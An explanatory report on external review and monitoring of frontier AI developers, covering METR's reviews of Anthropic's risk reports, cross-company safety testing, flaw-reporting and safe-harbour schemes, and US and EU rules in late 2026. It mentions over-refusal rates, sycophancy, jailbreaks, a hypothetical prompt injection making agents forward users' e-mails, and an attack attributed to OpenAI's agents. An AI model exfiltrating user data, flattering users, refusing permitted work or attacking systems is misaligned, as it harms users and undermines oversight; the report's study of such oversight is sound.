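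That threshold is the point at which AI speeds up research enough for Anthropic to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its AI development much more closely. In its public report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. That made the public statement literally true, but a reader would not have guessed how close the company was to the threshold. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

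Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put it less cautiously. She wrote that, from her reading of the evidence and Anthropic's policy, the threshold had already been crossed (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). By contrast, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that an unusually large training run accounted for part of the jump in test scores, and that without it the scores showed progress only about 1.4 times as fast. A certificate that said "low risk" would have hidden this useful disagreement.

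METR's two reviews of automated research support different parts of the case for peer review. In the spring, METR found bad reasoning mostly by reading the argument and the survey behind it carefully. In the autumn, it needed private data to find that a true sentence was misleading, and its work was close to an audit except that there was no agreed standard. Peer review can therefore start with very little access, but a reviewer who has only the company's document will mostly find faults that are visible in it.

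Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes an updated threshold for automated AI research, which answered part of METR's earlier criticism. The company now had to consider acceleration that fell short of full automation. METR may have influenced this change, but Anthropic could have reached the same view on its own as its models took over more of its research.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

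In 2025, OpenAI used peer review for a question that outsiders would have struggled to test themselves. It was preparing to release gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone could download and retrain. Safeguards are much less useful for such models because a malicious user can try to train them away. OpenAI wanted to know whether such a user could raise the models to what its safety policy calls "High" capability in areas such as biology or cyberattack.

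OpenAI retrained its models to be as dangerous as it could make them. Few organisations outside the large AI companies had the computing power and expertise to repeat the work. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company instead spent several weeks showing outside experts its retraining method and records of the models' test runs, and asking them what to change.

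The experts' recommendations led OpenAI to change the final retraining process. OpenAI published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers can judge those reasons, which makes the review easier to assess than one where the company only thanks its reviewers. Other developers considering releasing a model's weights can also copy the method and consult a list of the method's known weaknesses.

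Still, this is OpenAI's own account of how well the process worked. The company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it checks their publications for confidentiality and accuracy before approving them. Its standard contract treats even the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A reviewer who thought OpenAI had rejected a suggestion for poor reasons would have needed its permission to publish any argument that used such material.

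### Companies testing one another's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let each other's researchers run safety tests on models that were already public, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both companies published their findings that August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic also saw some sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in nearly every model from both companies.

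OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, less well than o3. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often but also made more things up.

The results on factual questions show why it helps to have a rival test a model. Each company had settled on a different balance between refusing and guessing, and testers used to one balance would notice the drawbacks of the other. A competitor's tests are also new the first time they are used, so the developer can't have trained its model to pass them.

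The two companies' reviews of each other's models are less useful as a check on a release, because the models were already on sale and neither company examined the other's training records or its reasons for thinking the models safe. Each company also knew that it would soon read the other's verdict on its own products. That could encourage both to be fair, but it could also encourage them to soften their criticism.

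It is unclear whether the two companies have repeated the exercise. OpenAI's account of its outside testing, published three months later, covers independent evaluations, reviews of methods and trials by subject experts, but not tests by rival developers. Neither company had a duty to continue the exercise, and an exchange that depends on goodwill between competitors is easy to drop when competition intensifies.

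### Standing expert panels

A standing panel can discuss a company's products without the company's invitation. The best-known panel, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produces the International AI Safety Report. The report summarises for governments what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how good the evidence is. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD back it. The report is peer review of a whole field's claims, and governments with few AI experts can use it to judge what companies tell them.

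The panel's first report appeared in January 2025. By October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had to publish an update. In those months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. More frequent updates help track general trends, but the panel mainly synthesises existing research, so it can't tell a government whether a particular company's unpublished safety argument is any good.

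The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel with a more direct role. If its independent experts suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, they can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office, but not the panel, can then demand documents, evaluate the model or, in a serious case, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

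The alert does not oblige the AI Office to act. Partly for that reason, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, objected when a draft of the panel's procedures required a qualified majority of the experts to issue one. Its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) proposed a simple majority instead, and a public summary of what the AI Office decided after each alert. The summary seems more important, because if an official can ignore a warning without explaining why, the panel has little more power than a reviewer whom a company can ignore.

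### Friends, rivals and published disagreement

The main objection to peer review is that the profession is too small. People who can critique a frontier developer's safety argument tend to know the people who wrote it, and may hope to work with them again. Others may work for competitors and have a reason to exaggerate a fault, or to overlook one in case their own company is reviewed next. METR wrote every outside review of Anthropic's reports described above. Even if its staff are scrupulous, they could miss the same kind of flaw in every review.

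Reviewers also have little power over whether a review happens or what follows from it. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's review of the February report, though it did not. By November, it could only redact METR's work on automated research. But in METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. The company said the material could help other developers go faster. This is a real concern, but it means that peer review spreads the least knowledge about the research that interests rivals most.

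Supporters reply that ignoring a public disagreement harms a company. Some evidence supports this. On the day METR published its November findings, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded at length, though no law required him to. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

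Anthropic's disclosures to investors may be a more important consequence, but the link to METR is uncertain. On 2 November, three days before the reviews came out, the company amended the prospectus for its planned share sale. It warned that it might soon reach its acceleration threshold, although it had not concluded that any current model had done so, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026). Rodriguez writes that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, but did not say how it would respond.

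The first of these disclosures came before publication, so publication can't have caused it. Anthropic may have known what METR was going to say, but it also had its own data and lawyers. Companies that sell shares to the public can be sued for misleading investors, so they have good reason not to make more confident claims in a prospectus than a reviewer who has seen their private numbers would make. If this was part of the motive, METR's criticism had more force because an older law, written without AI in mind, already made it legally risky to leave out bad news.

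## The case for monitoring by users, outside researchers and affected communities

METR saw Anthropic's private numbers only because Anthropic agreed to show them. Supporters of community monitoring want checks that don't depend on a company's consent. They include Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League; Sasha Costanza-Chock, whose research covers who gets to audit AI; and Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

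The main argument for outside monitoring is that auditors invited by a company examine only what it lets them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from software that screens job applicants. Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors would ask. HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results. Auditors working on such terms could answer every question honestly and still miss the most serious fault.

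Outsiders can also speak for people whom a company has little commercial reason to listen to. A firm that sells software to the police will attend to what officers want, but the residents of the areas they patrol have to live with the software's mistakes. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) makes a similar case for Europe, arguing that audits by researchers and civil society are a vital addition to the AI Act.

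Company programmes that give researchers special access don't fully meet this concern, because the company still picks the researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes. It also cites Costanza-Chock's work on the problems that arise when auditors represent only part of the population.

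### The audits of commercial face analysis

The best-known evidence that outsiders find different faults comes from older and simpler AI than today's chatbots. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru could do this from outside, by giving the systems photographs and recording the answers.

Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the usual test photographs hid poor performance on darker-skinned people. In two common collections, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a system could do badly on the rest and still get a good overall score. They built a new collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, with a balance of genders and skin types, and calculated the errors for each group separately. *Gender Shades* reports error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most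 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the systems of the three companies named in the first audit to find out whether publicity had changed anything. They also tested the systems of two companies that the first audit had not named.

| | Named in 2018 (IBM, Microsoft, Face++) | Not named in 2018 (Amazon, Kairos) |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors of up to 34.7% | Not tested |
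| Darker-skinned women, second audit | Errors down by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points | Errors of 31.37% (Amazon) and 22.50% (Kairos) |
| Everyone, second audit | Errors down by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points | Errors of 8.66% (Amazon) and 6.60% (Kairos) |

All three named companies updated their products within seven months of the first audit, according to a summary of Raji and Buolamwini's paper. Their highest initial error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7%, and the smallest improvement was 17.7 points, so all three must have reduced their error rates for this group to 17% or less. Both unnamed companies had error rates above 17% for the same group.

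This is fairly good evidence that naming a company can get a fault repaired, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also had time to study the published method, and may have improved more on that kind of photograph than in general. Even taken at face value, the comparison suggests that publicity may work mainly on the companies it names. Amazon and Kairos could have read the 2018 paper and checked their own products, but their error rates suggest that it had little effect on them.

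Later government work supported the general concern. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested face recognition systems for years before it first measured differences between demographic groups in 2019. Raji and colleagues report that it had therefore overlooked that systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. NIST tested how well systems recognised a particular person rather than how well they guessed gender, so its results don't confirm the figures in *Gender Shades*. But they show that a public body with expert staff and regular access to companies' products can miss a serious fault because it didn't test for it.

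A company can also use an outsider's test for its own purposes. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, advertised that its system was perfectly accurate for every demographic group, as measured by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. This accuracy claim did not address the legal complaints about how the company had collected images of people's faces.

### How outsiders monitor AI now

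Researchers still test products through public access. They have found that chatbot safeguards can fail when a user writes in a language with little training data, and that some jailbreaks work on models from several companies.

Public access doesn't show what a system does to other people, so researchers also ask users to pool examples or donate data. This is particularly useful for chatbots. As Longpre and colleagues point out, chatbots' answers are private, whereas many social media posts are public. But companies have sometimes tried to stop such projects. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers at New York University who were studying how it targeted advertisements, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

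Bug bounties pay people who report faults. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Incident databases collect reports of harm from journalists, users and researchers, usually without paying for them.

Unlike other unappointed monitors, whistleblowers can see inside a company. Raji and colleagues write that Google dismissed researchers who had criticised large language models, and that Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. If staff can't raise such concerns internally, a regulator or journalist may be the only person who will act on them. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies 16 questions about their whistleblowing policies, compared with six about outside testing before release. Even when a company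 has a good policy, the public often can't check a whistleblower's account, as in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026.

### Where a report can stall

Suppose a researcher finds that invisible text on a web page can make AI agents from several companies forward a user's private e-mails to a stranger. She has to tell someone who can fix it.

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI product may have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) looked at 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 8% of the companies that provide the underlying models lacked one, but researchers may not know these channels exist. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Many of the researchers they spoke to were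 unaware of the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The company then has to accept reports of that kind of fault. Stolen e-mails would probably qualify, because the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers attacks of this kind if they work at least half the time. A jailbreak would have been harder to report, because OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, although the company occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers. Piao and colleagues found that eight of the 11 company policies that took a position on jailbreaks excluded them. Google's reasons were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, which is a weak argument when the user is asking how to make a weapon, and that a complete fix may be infeasible.

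The reporting form can also cause problems. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while one run by the research organisation MITRE had 53. A short form attracts more reports but may omit details engineers need. Most forms asked for the model's name, but fewer asked for its version or whether the person had used it through a website or another company's software. Without those details, an engineer may be unable to reproduce the fault and may close the report.

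If the first company accepts the report, the others may never hear of it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The researcher therefore has to contact each company herself. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

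A fault may remain unfixed even after someone reports it. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and other researchers warned several companies that a single invisible change to a text could disrupt their language software. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

FLARE-AI, built by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, tries to remove some of these obstacles. Its form begins with three yes-or-no questions, requires only six fields and produces one report that software can read and send to many recipients. In July 2026 it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. A better form should help with the middle of the process, but it can't make a company fix the problems people report.

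### Safe harbour and flaw disclosure

Researchers who look for dangerous behaviour often have to break a company's terms of service, which forbid users to do so. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts had been suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator could reproduce other people's work.

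"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules, and to treat their testing as authorised under American anti-hacking law. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and to offer an appeal if a suspension occurs. A university or nonprofit could vouch for researchers in advance, so that the company wouldn't have to investigate every applicant.

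In return, researchers would report faults promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Without this condition, a company could withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it disliked. The proposal would not protect researchers from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out.

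*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes what should happen after a researcher finds a flaw. Piao and colleagues summarize such proposals as calling for standard reports, legal protection and a way to pass warnings along the supply chain. Such warnings matter when, for example, a bank's chatbot runs on another company's model and only that company can fix it.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the 2024 paper. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

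In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for others, launched a standard safe harbour text for AI research. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action against researchers, grants them limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports them if somebody else sues them. In its guidance, HackerOne cites both proposals and says that a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith. But adoption is voluntary and does not change which products or faults a company accepts reports about.

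Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean it has adopted the new terms. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside research. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to coordinate the timing with it. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network. For its bounty on biological risks, it chooses among applicants and makes them sign a non-disclosure agreement. This may be sensible for biology, but a researcher who accepts those terms is closer to an invited auditor.

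Lawmakers have done more to support the reporting of AI incidents than to protect outside researchers. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking statute, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research. California's Senate Bill 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to a state office and protects certain employees who report serious dangers. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents. None of these measures gives outside researchers a right to test a model.

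### Why a count of reports is not a rate of harm

The AI Incident Database held 1,130 incidents at the end of 2024, according to Piao and colleagues. The total depends on how many people use AI and how many of those harmed report it, as well as on how dangerous AI is, so a rise does not by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous.

Suppose a chatbot harms 100 people in a year and one in ten reports it, producing 10 reports. The next year, the company cuts the number of people harmed to 50 and adds a prominent reporting button, and four in ten report. There are now 20 reports, so harm seems to have doubled even though it fell by half.

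People also differ in how readily they complain. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that residents of low-income and minority areas in American cities were less likely to complain to the city about street conditions. But early complaints to the US consumer finance regulator seemed, if anything, to be more common from minority neighbourhoods, so analysts can't correct every database by assuming that poorer people report less. Counting incidents is also a poor way to measure harm, since one entry may concern a single insult and another thousands of wrongly refused benefits.

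Reports from users and affected communities are useful for deciding where to look. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that complaints about American nursing homes predicted how the homes would do at their next inspection, and that reports of suspected vaccine side effects helped to identify real safety problems. They suggest a national reporting system for AI that would direct auditors to products with repeated complaints. Auditors with access to those products could then find the cause.

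Incident databases can also reveal problems that security bounties don't cover. Piao and colleagues linked 320 incidents to 47 AI companies and found that most public incidents concerned harmful content, while companies and academics concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. Journalists may be more likely to notice harmful content than a data leak, so the true difference could be smaller. Still, a company that judged its product by its security bounty would learn little about many of the problems that upset its users.

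### Access, noise and dangerous details

Critics of community monitoring can fairly object that outsiders don't have enough access. A researcher who gets a refusal from a chatbot may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the question. The company may also change the model before anyone can repeat the test. And outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally.

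A company with internal access won't necessarily notice a problem first. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on its systems before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Outsiders can often tell that something has gone wrong, even if they can't explain why. Their limited access is therefore a good reason to have auditors as well as outside monitoring, rather than in place of it.

Noise is a more practical problem, because anyone can submit a report and somebody has to read it. Raji and colleagues describe research finding that restaurant hygiene notices were a poor guide to food safety and led inspectors to spend time arguing over the notices' accuracy instead of dealing with hazards. Companies can reduce the burden by asking for a reproducible example, as OpenAI does. This works reasonably well for security researchers but badly for somebody who believes that an algorithm wrongly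 refused her a loan, because she can't rerun the decision with a different name or address. An incident database can accept her complaint without proof, but then an investigator has to look for similar cases.

The hardest objection is that publishing a detailed account of a jailbreak helps anyone who wants to use it as well as the people who repair it. The stakes can be high. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would also attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports it produces.

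The usual 90-day delay comes from software security, where the company can normally release a fix before the details become public. Some jailbreaks have no complete fix, so the details may be almost as dangerous after 90 days. Keeping them secret indefinitely would protect the company from embarrassment as well as the public from attack. AI Frontiers suggests telling policymakers that a jailbreak exists, and telling users and the wider public when it is safe. A researcher could, for instance, publish which safeguard failed and how seriously, but give the working prompt only to the developer and a trusted outside body. Other researchers would be less able to check the claim, but customers would at least know that the safeguard had failed.

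## Public inspection, licensed private reviewers or voluntary review

A researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak can report it to the developer but can't make the developer fix it. A government could if the law gave it that power. People who agree that outsiders should check AI companies disagree about how far the state should use such power. The state could inspect the companies itself, license private firms to regulate them, or leave review to companies' voluntary agreements.

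### The case for public inspection

A public inspector's main advantage is that a company can't turn it away. The companies in METR's pilot could leave at any point without METR disclosing it. An inspector with legal powers could demand records from companies that would never have volunteered, and those may be the ones that most need inspecting.

A public authority could also stop a release. A private auditor who finds a serious fault the day before a launch can report it, and perhaps publish the report, but cannot stop the launch. Few people would want a private firm to have the power to block a product, because the public could not remove a firm that misused that power.

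Whether a product is safe enough is also partly a political question. Experts may be able to estimate that a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, but they can't determine from their expertise whether other people should have to accept that risk. A government that accepts it has to answer to voters. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) makes a similar point about the Trump administration's own review of AI models, calling public oversight of the government essential to any such review. A public inspector that works in secret therefore loses much of its advantage over a private one.

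American car safety shows how public inspection can work. A federal agency crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to an Associated Press report reproduced in HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Buyers can compare the results, and manufacturers can't choose a more lenient tester.

Supporters of public inspection also argue that private audits give false comfort. Suppose an auditor reports that a company's monitoring of its AI system follows its written policy. A hospital that buys the system may conclude that it is safe and do less testing of its own. People could then be less safe than with no audit, even though the report was accurate.

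A government approval can mislead in the same way, perhaps more so because people may trust it more. The criticism is strongest against private auditors who lack access. A public inspector can compel a company to hand over a record, while an auditor without that power must reach a conclusion without the record or decline to give one. Clear labels such as the AI Assurance Levels would help careful readers, but many customers will only look at whether the company passed.

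### The case for licensed private regulators

Public inspection requires experts the state may not be able to hire. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments decide what AI regulation should achieve and leave private firms to work out how to achieve it. Both had ties to companies that such a scheme might cover. Hadfield was working with OpenAI as well as at the University of Toronto, and Clark was at Anthropic.

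Hadfield and Clark argue that existing regulation has a technical deficit and a democratic one. Legislators and judges don't understand AI systems well enough to write detailed rules, so they leave the details to private standards organisations. Most of the experts on those organisations' committees work for companies that will have to follow the standards, and the public must pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on 14 AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization, and the licence forbade them to share the documents.

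Some of these standards also deal with questions that engineers have no special authority to answer. An engineer can calculate how often a hiring program rejects women, but how large a difference the law should tolerate is a question for legislatures and courts. Hadfield and Clark would therefore divide the work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
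2. Private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. Each company in the field must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and can penalise violations.
5. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

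For example, a regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from its clients' vehicles and use machine learning to detect risky driving. The government would compare accident rates under different regulators. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because all would have to achieve the same outcome.

Licensed private regulators would go further than the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, because they could give companies orders. Hadfield and Clark expect the chance of profit to attract engineers and investors who would never work for a government agency. The state would also have less to supervise, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. A regulator could hold licences in several countries, so a company wouldn't have to satisfy a different regulator in each, and every country would still set its own required outcomes.

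Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a private regulator, which sells its services to the companies it regulates, may help them cheat. Their proposal therefore works only if the government checks the results, and governments have neglected this before. They cite Boeing's 737 MAX and the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes.

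Frontier AI is also a difficult market for this scheme. Hadfield and Clark say that competition between regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI. Six companies signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker. If two regulators shared the other five, either could lose a third or more of its income if a single client left, and would therefore find it hard to be strict.

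The required outcome may be even harder to check. Suppose a government wants the chance of an AI disaster to stay below one in 1,000 a year. Under a regulator that allowed a chance of one in 100 a year, there would still be a 95% chance of no disaster in five years, compared with 99.5% under a regulator that just met the target. The government couldn't tell from their records which regulator had met the target, so it would have to judge their methods. That takes the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make less necessary.

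Licensing seems better suited to harms that happen often enough to be counted, such as car accidents, fraud or biased hiring. Hadfield and Clark offer it as an addition to other kinds of regulation and don't claim that it suits every use of AI.

### The case for voluntary review

Supporters of voluntary review worry that a legislature will turn its current misunderstandings into law. New York's experience gives this worry some support. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained in an accompanying memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature rewrote the law within months, before it took effect, which shows that legislators can make mistakes but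 can sometimes correct them quickly.

Mandatory checks can also delay useful products. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before a developer releases them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If new models arrive every three to four months, as Dean Ball estimated, a 90-day review could take at least three-quarters of the time between them. Delay can also make people less safe, because trusted partners get early access partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and they can't start until they have the model.

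The best argument for voluntary review is that it has been fast. In September 2026, Amodei pledged to embed evaluators in Anthropic, and METR's staff were working there by mid-October. California also passed a law on AI auditors that September, but it doesn't require them to register until January 2029. A company may also be more open with a reviewer it has invited than with an inspector who is collecting evidence for a fine.

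The federal government has largely taken this side. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists reducing burdensome regulation among the aims of the June order. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, added that safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions", which doesn't seem to support relying on companies' promises alone.

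It is hard to know how voluntary the recent progress was. OpenAI named its four outside evaluators just after California sued it. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. OpenAI had other reasons to act, including the White House accord, but a company that expects lawsuits and new laws has a strong motive to invite reviewers. If legal pressure produced some of these promises, governments can't assume that companies would keep them once it was gone.

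A voluntary promise also needs public terms if reputational pressure is to enforce it. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it didn't disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would begin (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so the public couldn't criticise a company for breaking its terms.

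### What the rules required in December 2026

By December 2026, the main American and European measures included elements of all three approaches. Most relied on companies to publish information, and few required frontier developers to admit outside reviewers.

| Measure | When it applies | Who is covered | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | Usually expected of companies that signed the code of practice |
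| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; registration from January 2029 in the statute, with some deadlines later moved forward by about a year | Auditors who check compliance with the state's AI laws | Voluntary for the company |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Frontier AI developers | Independent audits of safety compliance |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Not required, but developers must disclose how far they used it |
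| White House accord | Signed September 2026; external auditor due by 31 December | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Promised, without legal force |

The EU comes closest to public inspection. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

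The Act doesn't require these developers to hire an outside evaluator. Companies can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice, which generally does require one. The developer chooses the evaluator, and doesn't need one if its model is about as safe as another already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Under the code, developers should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to reduce the risk. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

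The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so public inspection is compatible with private expertise. These experts could rely on the Commission's legal right of access, which an auditor hired by the company lacks.

California has moved towards licensing, but without the compulsion that Hadfield and Clark consider necessary. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that companies don't need an audit to do business in the state. AB 1405 instead regulates the people who offer audits of compliance with state law. An auditor must register, avoid interests that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and keep its reports for at least ten years. It can't assess its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit within the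 past 12 months. The state publishes information about the auditors. Their reports must include the audit's scope, the results, supporting documents and measures to fix faults.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of government-credentialed Independent Verification Organizations. Mondaq notes that an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability for harm, which is the part of Fathom's similar proposal that critics dislike most. The audits check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, but don't require it to achieve a measured result such as a low accident rate. A company could pass, cause harm that the state's laws had not anticipated, and then use the audit in its defence.

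In his executive order of 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom also considers placing these organisations inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government would verify. California has already made independent child safety audits compulsory for operators of companion chatbots through SB 1119, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

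Illinois requires audits of frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the state's SB 315 as similar to California's SB 53, but with independent safety compliance audits added. A company operating in both states will therefore need an outside auditor for Illinois, even though California leaves that choice to the company.

New York gives a public agency more of the work. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will oversee frontier developers, which the law defines as those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers third-party evaluation and give the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must also disclose in their reports on new models how involved third-party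 evaluators were in their risk assessments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers choose these evaluators themselves, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

Developers can redact these public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must justify the redactions and keep records, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million. A large developer that fails to file its disclosure statement faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law, 2026). Even the largest of these sums would be small for a company with revenue in the billions.

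The state has also founded a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help the new office review companies' frameworks. The centre began with $55 million in donations and capital. If it can hire good researchers, New York may depend less on evaluators the companies choose.

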